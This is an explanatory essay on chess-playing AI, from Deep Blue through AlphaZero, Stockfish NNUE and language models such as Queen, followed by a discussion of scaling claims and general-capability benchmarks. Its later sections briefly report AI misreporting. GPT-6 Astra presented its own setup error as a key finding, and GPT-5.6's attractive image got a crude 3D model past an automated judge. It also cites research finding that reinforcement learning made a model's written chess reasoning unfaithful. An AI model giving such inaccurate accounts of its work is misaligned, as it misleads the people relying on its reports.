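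That score corresponds to a lead of only about 50 rating points, so the contest was closer than the six losses suggest. Critics had objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an artificial time limit in an earlier match, in 2017, and the longer match dealt with most of those complaints. The two programs still ran on different kinds of chip, so it is hard to say which got more computing power per move. But AlphaZero searched only a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish 8, which still used an evaluation written by people, and this shows how much a good evaluation can help.

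### Buying strength in advance

AlphaZero did most of its computing before the match, while Deep Blue did nearly all of its computing during the game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far computing before play can replace computing during play in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played about 700 million games against each other. Jones fixed the rating scale by playing the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

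Ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until play was perfect. Jones sums this up by saying that a player needs about twice its opponent's computing power to win two thirds of the games. A toy model gives the same figure. Each player picks as many random numbers as its computing power allows, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many picks wins two thirds of the time. A tenfold advantage wins ten games for each loss, which is worth 400 points on the Elo scale. The slope Jones measured is a little steeper, and the chess slope of 242 points is much shallower, partly because so many chess games are drawn.

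The computing needed for perfect play also grew predictably with board size, increasing sevenfold with each extra row. Results on small boards were good predictors of results on larger ones.

Training and search could be traded for each other over a wide range. A player with ten times the training could search about 15 times less during a game and play just as well, until it was looking at only a single position. Jones had expected extra search to take much less computing than extra training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a network needs training only once and can then play any number of games. Jones warned that the smooth pattern might be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are very simple.

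For their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros trained AlphaZero players for Connect Four and Pentago. They found that playing strength followed regular curves with nearly the same slopes in both games. If the pattern extends to larger games, DeepMind's networks for Go and chess were much too small for the computing used to train them.

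### A learned evaluation inside a conventional engine

Stockfish's developers adopted learned evaluation without giving up alpha-beta search. In 2020 they added an NNUE, a type of small neural network that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square in relation to the king. Most moves change only a few of those inputs, so the program updates the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to score millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. The developers trained it largely on scores from engine searches, so it learned to estimate the result of a search without running one. A release in 2024 removed the last of the handwritten evaluation.

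Thompson and colleagues rate the best version of Stockfish in July 2021 at 3547, 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Later versions are stronger. Under the Elo formula, the 2021 version's expected score against Carlsen at his best is about 98 percent, though engine and human ratings are not strictly comparable.

Stockfish and AlphaZero ended up more alike than their search speeds suggest. Both use a neural network to evaluate positions and a search to check those evaluations. The main remaining difference is that Stockfish runs a small network on very many positions, while AlphaZero runs a large one on far fewer.

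### A general method and a general system

AlphaZero's training method is general because people can apply it to many games with few changes, but the chess player it produced is narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and neither the chess network nor Deep Blue could play Go. Moving to a new game did take less work than it would have with Deep Blue. To learn shogi, AlphaZero needed only the rules and several more hours of training, with no new chips or handwritten features.

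*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* reported that Monte Carlo tree search had succeeded beyond Go, in other areas of AI, within a few years of 2006. But AlphaZero's training loop still needs fixed rules and a clear winner.

DeepMind's later systems removed some of these requirements. MuZero, from 2019, searches without the rules, using a model it learns of how a game changes after each move. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set records on 57 Atari video games. It still had to practise on the real games and be given the legal moves for its current position.

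Student of Games, which DeepMind published in 2023, plays poker and the board game Scotland Yard as well as chess and Go. It handles the hidden information in poker and Scotland Yard by tracking how likely each possibility is. It beat the strongest openly available poker program but was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

| System | What people supplied for each game | What one trained player could play |
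|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Rules built into chips, thousands of features, opening books | Chess |
| Logistello (1997) | Rules and a list of board patterns | Othello |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | One game |
| MuZero (2019) | A game to practise on and the current legal moves | One game |
| Student of Games (2023) | Rules, including who can see what | One game |

Each step widened the range of games the method could learn, but every trained player remained a specialist. That was partly DeepMind's choice, because a specialist plays better for the same amount of training. In 2022 the company built Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned mostly by imitating records of specialist systems and people. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of its 604 tasks.

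## General language models that play chess

Large language models are more general than Deep Blue but weaker at chess. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, can write programs, answer questions and draft documents because their developers trained them on enormous amounts of text. They can also play chess, although nobody designed them for it. In tests in October 2026, both models played like strong amateurs, hundreds of rating points below Deep Blue.

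### How a language model picks a move

A language model predicts how a text continues. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. To get a chess move, someone has to write the game as text and ask for the next move.

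*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes standard notations for writing chess as text. FEN puts a position on one line, where a row of eight white pawns becomes PPPPPPPP and an empty row becomes 8. PGN records all the moves of a game. UCI gives a move as its starting and finishing squares, such as e2e4. These notations are so common online that they almost certainly appear in language models' training data.

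*An investigation into how a honey bee-sized neural network learns to play* (2026) describes a network with fewer than a million parameters, trained only to predict the next token in a million online chess games written as plain text. It writes each move as five tokens and chooses which piece to move at the third. Nobody gave it the rules, but 85.9 percent of its first attempts at a move were legal.

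Deep Blue's move generator worked from the rules and a stored board, but a language model has neither. Suppose White has a rook on a1 and a pawn on a2. The move a1a5 looks ordinary as text because it is legal in many other games. It is illegal here only because the pawn blocks the rook, and the model has to work that out from the text. If the text contains only the moves so far, the model must reconstruct the whole position, and one mistake can spoil every later move.

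*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models proposed legal moves in the same positions when they saw the current board and when they saw only the moves so far. The models in this table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. None had a list of legal moves.

| Model | Legal moves, given the board | Legal moves, given only the game so far |
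|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |

Even the best of these rates is a handicap over a whole game. A model that plays a legal move 98 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one. At 85.5 percent, the chance is about 0.2 percent. Most researchers therefore let models try again after an illegal move or give them a list of legal moves, and either choice affects the result.

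### The 2025 tests

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science website, launched Game Arena, where language models play each other. It opened with an eight-model knockout tournament in which the first model to score 2.5 points won the match, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. Chessdom reports that o3 won and that the models worked only from text, without tools or validation of their moves. The organisers based their ranking on a larger set of games, with more than 40 matches between each pair of models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Since the models play only each other, the ranking doesn't show how they would do against people.

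Liu and colleagues added two outside opponents to their tournament of 13 models and more than 800 games. One picked legal moves at random. The other was Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1600 on the chess site Lichess. No language model beat Maia-1100, and some did worse than the random player, often because they forfeited games by breaking the rules or the required answer format. In the tournament's ratings, Maia-1100 had 2220, the best language model, o3, had 1948, and the random player had 1524.

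*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models, first against an opponent that moved at random. Each model played 30 games as Black and could retrieve the current board, list the legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it made three invalid attempts in a row or took ten turns of conversation without moving. Reasoning models won 45.4 percent of their games on average, and other models won 0.7 percent. Models without reasoning rarely lost by checkmate. They lost 71.9 percent of their games because they failed to follow the instructions, and drew most of the rest because they couldn't checkmate the random opponent.

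The test setup strongly affected these results. OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3 percent in the standard version, but 96.7 percent when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move. Removing the list of legal moves from the standard version lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7 to 36.7 percent but raised o4-mini's from 73.3 to 86.7 percent. Each setting had 30 games, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the scores clearly depended on more than chess skill.

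Kolasani and colleagues then matched the strongest models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level corresponds to a chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds 125 points. On this scale, o3 at low effort had a rating of 758, slightly above the average chess.com player.

Chess training also improved a language model at other tasks. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chess conversations, then on games from their tournament, and finally by rewarding moves that Stockfish rated highly. Its chess rating rose from 1335 to 1776 when it was given a list of legal moves, and it also improved on tests of programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. Without the list it still played poorly, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it relied partly on memorised patterns. But improving Deep Blue's chips could not have produced even a modest gain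 in programming ability.

### Queen, a language model with an engine inside

In October 2026, Princeton researchers Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen published *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, which reports the strongest chess results so far for a system that writes in ordinary language. They joined SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model, to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The resulting system, Queen, plays a move and explains it in English.

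They built it in three stages:

1. They connected the two networks with a bridge of about 470 million adjustable numbers, through which the language model can consult the engine network's internal description of each square as it writes. Then they trained only the bridge, plus new tokens for the squares and pieces, on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or which moves would be legal after a given sequence.
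2. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations of 15,000 positions, at a cost of $652. The researchers discarded those that recommended illegal or bad moves and trained Queen on the 8,602 that remained.
3. Queen proposed three moves in each of many positions and analysed the position after each one. Another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. The researchers threw out any that Stockfish judged worse than Queen's first answer, trained Queen on the rest, and repeated the process seven times.

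The third stage works much like AlphaZero's training loop, but with written explanations instead of numerical estimates. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds.

The researchers rated each system on 32 games, four against each of eight engine opponents, including Stockfish limited to between 10 and 3,000 positions per move. They tied the rating scale to Lichess ratings. The 2987 rating for the engine network alone comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

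| Player | Rating | Chess engine inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network alone, without search | 2987 | It is one |
| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 | No |
| Queen, after seven rounds | 2697 | Yes |
| Median FIDE Master on Lichess | 2470 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2201 | No |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 | It is one |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 2071 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 1822 | No |
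| Queen, before the seven rounds | 1782 | Yes |
| The same early version, without the engine network | 514 | No |

Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the engine network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, and the resulting model lost all 32 games. Its rating of 514 is just the bottom of the scale in this test, because losing every game doesn't determine an Elo rating, and any lower rating would fit the results even better. The researchers ran this comparison only on the early version of Queen. Novaknown subtracts 514 from the final 2697 to conclude that the engine is worth 2,183 points, but the matching figure is 1782. Nobody knows how well a version without the engine would have played after seven more rounds.

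In a second comparison, the researchers kept the engine network but skipped the training questions about the board, and the model again lost every game. The language model needed both the engine's description of the position and training in how to read it.

Queen's chess skill comes mostly from specialist programs. Leela's network supplied its representation of the board, and Stockfish was used to choose which lessons to keep. The general models contributed less than the design suggests. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with templates based on Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation, that version was rated 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for Queen at the same point. Queen is also rated 290 points below the engine network alone, so putting the engine's knowledge into words weakened its play.

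Unlike Deep Blue, Queen can discuss its moves, but its explanations are less reliable than its chess. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated the accuracy of the chess ideas in Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 and those in its own explanations 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favoured its own explanations, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that Queen describes patterns that aren't on the board and that retraining can pass on these errors.

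It is also hard to tell whether an explanation gives the real reason for a move. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 538 of 1,000 positions that had at least five nearly equal moves. The researchers take this as a sign that Queen isn't simply copying Leela's move and inventing a justification, but the evidence is weak because a slightly inaccurate copy would also often choose a different move in such positions.

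### How far to trust the ratings

Thirty-two games leave a wide margin of error. Kolasani and colleagues give a formula for it, in which E is the player's expected score against each opponent and the sum runs over all the games:

margin = 1.96 / √( Σ E(1 − E) × (ln 10 / 400)² )

The October ratings have a margin of error of 160 to 180 points. Under the Elo formula, Gemini's 2201 corresponds to a score of about 10 out of 32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071 to about 7.5, so Gemini's lead amounts to two or three games and could easily be luck. Queen's 2697 corresponds to a score of 22, and luck can't plausibly explain a lead that large over Gemini. Bhaskar and colleagues played so few games because GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 a game.

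Queen may also have had an advantage that the margin of error does not account for. None of its eight opponents was a person, and four ran on Leela's software. Leela networks also anchored the scale. Part of Queen's training material came from its own games against Stockfish, some at settings close to those in the test.

Ratings from different studies are hard to compare. For example, o3 is rated 758 in one study and 1948 in another. The 758 is an estimate on the chess.com scale, with o3 at low effort. The 1948 comes from a pool of mostly weak players who all started at 1500, where even a player making random moves is rated 1524. Maia-1100 is rated about 620 points higher in that pool than on Lichess, so o3's level there was perhaps 1300 on the Lichess scale, though the same difference in skill may not equal the same number of points on both scales. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1869 on a leaderboard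 listed by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, compared with its 2201 in October.

Lichess ratings also run higher than FIDE's. The median FIDE Master is rated 2470 on Lichess, so Gemini's expected score against that player is only about 18 percent, well short of master strength.

Fixed opponents give a better idea of progress. In 2025, no model that Liu and colleagues tested could beat Maia-1100, which is rated about 1600 on Lichess. A year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about a third of the points against opponents rated between 1978 and 2865 on the Lichess scale. The improvement is large, though its exact size in rating points is unclear. None of these studies included GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the best models at the end of 2026 may well play better.

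### Chess networks that do not search

Leela's 2987 rating without search would have surprised programmers in the 1970s, whose programs got their strength from looking ahead. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already trained a similar system in 2024. Liu and colleagues describe it as a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers. It learned to imitate Stockfish's judgments and reached grandmaster level.

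Such a network picks a move after processing the position once, but its skill still depends on a great deal of search, because it learned to predict the results of Stockfish's earlier searches of the training positions. This is an extreme case of the trade-off that Jones measured in Hex, where training replaced search during play. The network shares its design with language models, but it is as narrow as Deep Blue and can only evaluate chess positions.

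Small specialist models can also beat larger chess-trained language models on puzzles. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on positions and their best moves. It beat ChessGPT, which is more than a hundred times its size, on 600 checkmate puzzles, and it beat the larger C1-4B on a wider set. A model can thus score well on puzzles by learning to match positions to moves, without the written reasoning that the larger models produce.

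Puzzle scores are also a poor measure of how well a model plays whole games. According to UofTCSSLab's *C1-4B*, that model finds the right move in 48.3 percent of its test puzzles when the prompt lists the legal moves, but it lost all 32 of its games in the Princeton test. A puzzle has one clearly best move and a wrong answer affects only that puzzle, whereas in a game the model has to find dozens of reasonable moves in a row, and one blunder can lose it.

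### Does longer reasoning work like search?

Before choosing a move, a reasoning model can write out candidate moves, the opponent's likely replies and its assessment of the results. This text resembles a game tree, and writing more of it improves play. Kolasani and colleagues found that o4-mini blundered on 11.2 percent of its moves at low reasoning effort and 4.2 percent at medium effort. Liu and colleagues found that the ratings of GPT-4.1 and two other models fell by 103 to 171 points when the models were not allowed to write any reasoning, though the margins of error overlap.

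Writing out more working therefore makes a language model stronger, much as searching extra plies did for Belle, but the extra computing guarantees less than it did in Deep Blue's search. A chess engine updates the board exactly after every move, at any depth. A language model has to keep track of each imagined position in its text or its internal calculations, and an error at the second move makes the rest of the analysis unreliable. The model also considers only the replies it generates, so it can miss a refutation, as the plausible-move generators of the 1960s did.

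Language models consider very few positions when they reason about a chess move. The explanations GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the Princeton test covered an average of 23.8 plies, although its hidden reasoning may have covered more. De Groot's chess master considered 44 positions. Kelly writes that language models use pattern recognition to narrow the search, as people do, and the comparison is fair in terms of the number of positions considered. In Shannon's terms, this reasoning is a very selective Type B search with a learned move generator and evaluation function.

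Adding more copies of a model does not help in the same way. Kolasani and colleagues had three copies of o4-mini at low reasoning effort propose moves and one at medium effort choose among them. This did slightly better than a single medium-effort copy, but five proposers did slightly worse than three. The copies probably tend to miss the same things, in which case adding more of them produces few new ideas.

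A language model's written reasoning may not determine its move, either. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains*, trained a language model on chess and found that reinforcement learning, which rewards good moves, made its written reasoning an unfaithful account of how it chose them. An engine's principal variation, the line of best play it expects, comes directly from the search that picked the move, but a language model's analysis may have no such connection to its choice. The improvement from longer reasoning is therefore better evidence that extra computation helps than that the model calculates in the way it describes.

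### When the model can use an engine

Game Arena did not allow tools, and Kolasani and colleagues gave models only the three actions needed to play. Outside such tests, many language models work as agents that can run programs on a computer. An agent asked to win a chess game could download the free program Stockfish and play its moves, which are far stronger than Deep Blue's. It could also write a simple alpha-beta program in a few hundred lines of code.

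Any competent agent with a chess engine would get roughly the engine's rating, so a match would no longer show which language model was better at chess. It would test only whether the agent could find the program, install it and pass moves back and forth correctly, a modest but general skill that Deep Blue lacked.

The chess engine Stockfish needs much less computation than GPT-5.6 Sol to play at a similar level. On the Princeton scale, it plays slightly better than the model when it examines only 100 positions per move, which takes an ordinary processor a tiny fraction of a second. A sensible agent that wanted to win would therefore leave the calculation to an engine, so researchers who want to know how well the model itself plays have to take the engine away.

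## What a narrow scaling success shows about claims of general capability

People on both sides of the argument about general AI cite Deep Blue. Sceptics point out that it reached the top of a hard intellectual game without coming any closer to general capability, meaning competence across many tasks, including ones a system wasn't built for. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, cites Deep Blue as an early case of general methods winning because they could use ever more computing power. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Sutton's claim is about methods and the sceptics' is about what one machine could do.

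### The first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four mistaken assumptions that lead to overconfident forecasts about AI. One is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum, so that a striking result on one task brings the field closer to general AI. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution", and IBM used similar words about Watson, its later question-answering system.

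Hubert Dreyfus argued that it is a mistake to treat success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and discussed it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Melanie Mitchell repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

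A monkey that climbs a 30-metre tree does get 30 metres closer to the moon, and its progress is measurable until it reaches the top. Deep Blue fits the comparison well. Its builders could have made it ten times as fast, which by their own planning figure would have added 200 rating points, but it would have gained no other skill. Early researchers did make the leap that Dreyfus complained of. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon declaring in 1960, the year a ten-year-old novice beat his chess program, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

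The comparison to climbing a tree to reach the moon is less useful for a system whose limits nobody knows yet, because progress so far doesn't show how much further the approach can go. Alongside Deep Blue and Watson, Mitchell lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". Developers have since scaled up the same approach and added further training, and the resulting models write software, draft policies and take on freelance design jobs. The description of GPT-3 has held up much better than the description of Deep Blue.

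Dreyfus was right that improvement at one task is not evidence of improvement at others. Performance on the others may still have improved, but finding out requires testing them.

Mitchell also warns that researchers often name a test after the ability they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension. When a machine beats the human score, headlines announce that computers read better than people, though the machine may have passed by picking up statistical patterns in the questions. People understood that an Elo rating measured only chess, but they exaggerated what a high rating showed because they believed that only a broadly capable mind could earn one.

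### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why that belief is reasonable about people and wrong about machines. François Chollet, then at Google, argues as follows:

1. Nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it well must have learned it, and the general ability they used to learn it would have let them learn many other things.
2. A machine can get its skill in other ways. Developers can build knowledge into it, which Chollet calls priors, or give it large amounts of training data, which he calls experience. With unlimited amounts of either, they can "buy" any level of skill they like.
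3. The level of skill therefore says little about the machine's own ability unless one also knows what the developers supplied. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience and the difficulty of the tasks.
4. It follows that no single task demonstrates intelligence, except one that consists of learning many new tasks.

Much of Deep Blue's skill came from priors and experience that its developers supplied. The priors included the rules wired into its chips, its 8,000 evaluation features and its opening book, and the experience was the team's summary of grandmaster games. Deep Blue learned almost nothing by itself, so by Chollet's definition it had close to no intelligence, even though it played at about Kasparov's level. He would credit the intelligence to the researchers, and he thinks people who credit the program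 confuse a process with its product.

A rule change would have exposed the difference between Kasparov's ability and Deep Blue's. If the organisers had announced before the sixth game that knights could no longer capture, Kasparov would have needed a few minutes to adjust. The programmers could have rewritten the software to apply the new rule in the first eight plies, but the chips would have kept treating knight captures as legal in the last four until Hsu designed replacement chips.

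Chollet also grades systems by how well they handle the unfamiliar. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every possibility does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game is new to it or its programmer. Deep Blue's endgame databases were of this sort. The rest of the machine did slightly better, since it judged middlegame positions that neither it nor its team had ever seen. Chollet calls this local generalisation, which means handling new cases of one familiar task. The next grade is broad generalisation, where a system handles a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations its creators did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would qualify, but Deep Blue fell far short of this grade.

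*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Knowledge also matters, since a patient would rather see a doctor who learned slowly but knows a lot than a brilliant first-year medical student.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task is the whole goal. A company that wants its accounts done has no reason to care how the software got good at accounts. His argument limits what people can infer from a skill, but it doesn't make the skill less useful. The number of skills a system gains also matters. Years of chip design and hand-tuning made Deep Blue good at one game, while language models, developed with far greater resources in text and computing power, gained some skill at thousands of tasks.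 Chollet could still say that these models learn inefficiently, but comparing them with Deep Blue would no longer show how widely they can be used.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws a more hopeful moral from the same history. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use the extra computing, mainly search and learning, overtake the handcrafted ones. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

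In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton writes that massive, deep search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess. He says they "were not good losers" and complained that brute force was not a general strategy.

This account fits the 1970s, when Slate and Atkin gave up screening moves, better than it fits the Deep Blue match. Deep Blue relied on expert chess knowledge as well as search, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has tested Sutton's claim against the record, calls it a triumph of both. The evidence supports him, since the team concentrated on the evaluation function before the rematch, and its chip, when slowed down, beat commercial programs of about the same speed.

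Deep Blue's special chips also fit awkwardly with Sutton's argument, which relies on ordinary computing getting cheaper and so helping every general method. Hsu got ahead of that trend by designing chips only for chess. To match Deep Blue's average speed in the match, a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 5 trillion instructions per second, at a time when a good home computer could run a few hundred million.

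Developments over the next two decades supported Sutton's view. Home computers reached Kasparov's level without chess chips, and learned evaluation replaced the handwritten kind. Nielsen agrees that AlphaZero and its successor MuZero support Sutton's essay much better than Deep Blue does. He thinks the problem is the word "ultimately". Hsu's team had to play in May 1997 and could not wait twenty years for a better method. The word also makes Sutton's claim hard to refute, because wherever handwritten knowledge still works better, a supporter can say that computers are not yet fast enough.

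Researchers who objected that brute-force search was not a general strategy also had a point, since alpha-beta search failed at Go. Chess is decent evidence that methods able to use more computing power eventually beat handwritten knowledge, at least when there is a clear way to keep score. A claim of general capability also needs evidence that a single system gains many abilities from the same computing power, which chess programs could not provide because they only played chess.

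### Moving the goalposts

AI enthusiasts have long complained that sceptics dismiss each new success, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck put it as a rule that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Hofstadter and Kasparov are good examples from chess. Both had expected a champion machine to have wide abilities, and both later decided that great chess didn't require them.

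After Deep Blue, sceptics had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. It could be such a test only if great play required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. A doctor would likewise stop trusting a test that kept coming back positive for healthy patients. Chollet makes much the same argument in reply to McCorduck. Hofstadter's forecast was still wrong, though, and someone who has misjudged what one task requires should be less sure about the next. Simon shifted his position too. He had expected a chess champion program to reveal the core of human thought, and he still called his forecasts a success when it didn't.

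Critics can show good faith by naming the next test before a machine passes it. Chollet did this in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples using only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Chollet argued that ARC could measure a human-like form of general intelligence.

Machines have now largely passed the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent, and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said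 at the launch that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

There are reasons to discount the score a little. MindStudio, a software company, notes that OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning between steps, and compared the result with those of older models that had no such help. The setup resembles the products people use, so it is fair to Astra, but the comparison is unfair to its predecessors. MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

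That caution follows from what Chollet wrote in 2019, though it may sound like the AI effect again. He wanted tasks that neither the system nor its developers had met before, but by the third version developers knew the style of the puzzles, if not the answers. Even so, Astra had to discover how each environment worked, whereas Deep Blue's builders had programmed in the rules of its one game, so putting the two systems in the same class would mean changing the standard after the fact.

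### Questions for a scaling claim

The chess record suggests four questions to put to anyone who argues from a rising curve to general capability.

1. Is the improving measure one task or many? Chess ratings rose for decades in a nearly straight line, and people who extended the line got the date of the champion roughly right. They learned nothing from it about any other task.
2. Does the same system do the new tasks? Programmers took alpha-beta search from chess to Othello, and DeepMind took AlphaZero's training loop from Go to shogi, but each resulting program played one game. A method that people have to rebuild for every task spreads only as fast as they can work.
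3. Does success need an exact simulator or a clear score? Deep Blue had both. When Go programmers lacked a usable score, faster computers did them little good.
4. Did performance rise on tasks nobody optimised for? This is Chollet's requirement turned into a measurement. For Deep Blue the answer was no.

A system can do well on some of these and badly on others, and current models do.

### Freelance work

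The Remote Labor Index measures how many real freelance jobs AI agents can do. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, its 240 projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and took the original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good.

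The figures for the earlier models come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and those for the last three from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Agent | Projects done as well as a professional |
|---|---|
| Best at the index's release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
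| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Unlike an Elo rating, the index covers many kinds of work, and a single model did all of it. The jobs had no exact simulator, since no program can compute how a client will react to a floor plan. On the first three questions, the index is much better evidence of general capability than anything in the history of chess. However, it covers only work that people can do on a computer and send as files.

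Only part of the gain comes from better models. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. It let Fable 5 spend $150 per project and the others $50. Gains in chess ratings also have more than one cause. Running old models in the new setup, much as Hippke ran new chess engines at old speeds, would help separate the causes.

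Scoring the work is also expensive. To reduce the cost, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched the human ones overall. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent, so at least 65 percent of its acceptances were mistakes. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. Catching this required opening the 3D model, which the judge could not reliably do. A chess evaluation function has the same weakness when a search picks out the positions that the function overrates.

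The fourth question is harder to answer. Developers publish their scores on the index, so they have a strong incentive to train for this kind of work.

### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a test from jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning experiments. Its graders use the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent and Fable 5.2 met 82 percent. None of the six models in the November test reached the employee standard on any task.

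A score of 82 percent does not mean that a model is 82 percent of the way to replacing an employee, because the missing items may be the hard ones. One failure in October involved a hard item of this kind. While planning a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It did not notice its mistake and reported the failures as a key finding about those models. The same system had earned a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games.

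General benchmarks were a poor guide here too. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but they finished 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the index for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and set the record in mathematics, but trailed by three points in software engineering. An Elo rating predicts results against almost any opponent fairly well, whereas the index average hides differences that matter to anyone choosing a model for a particular job.

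Epoch's tasks nearly meet the standard in the fourth question, since developers presumably did not train models to do Epoch's particular work. Performance on them rose quickly. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try.

### Tasks nobody trained for

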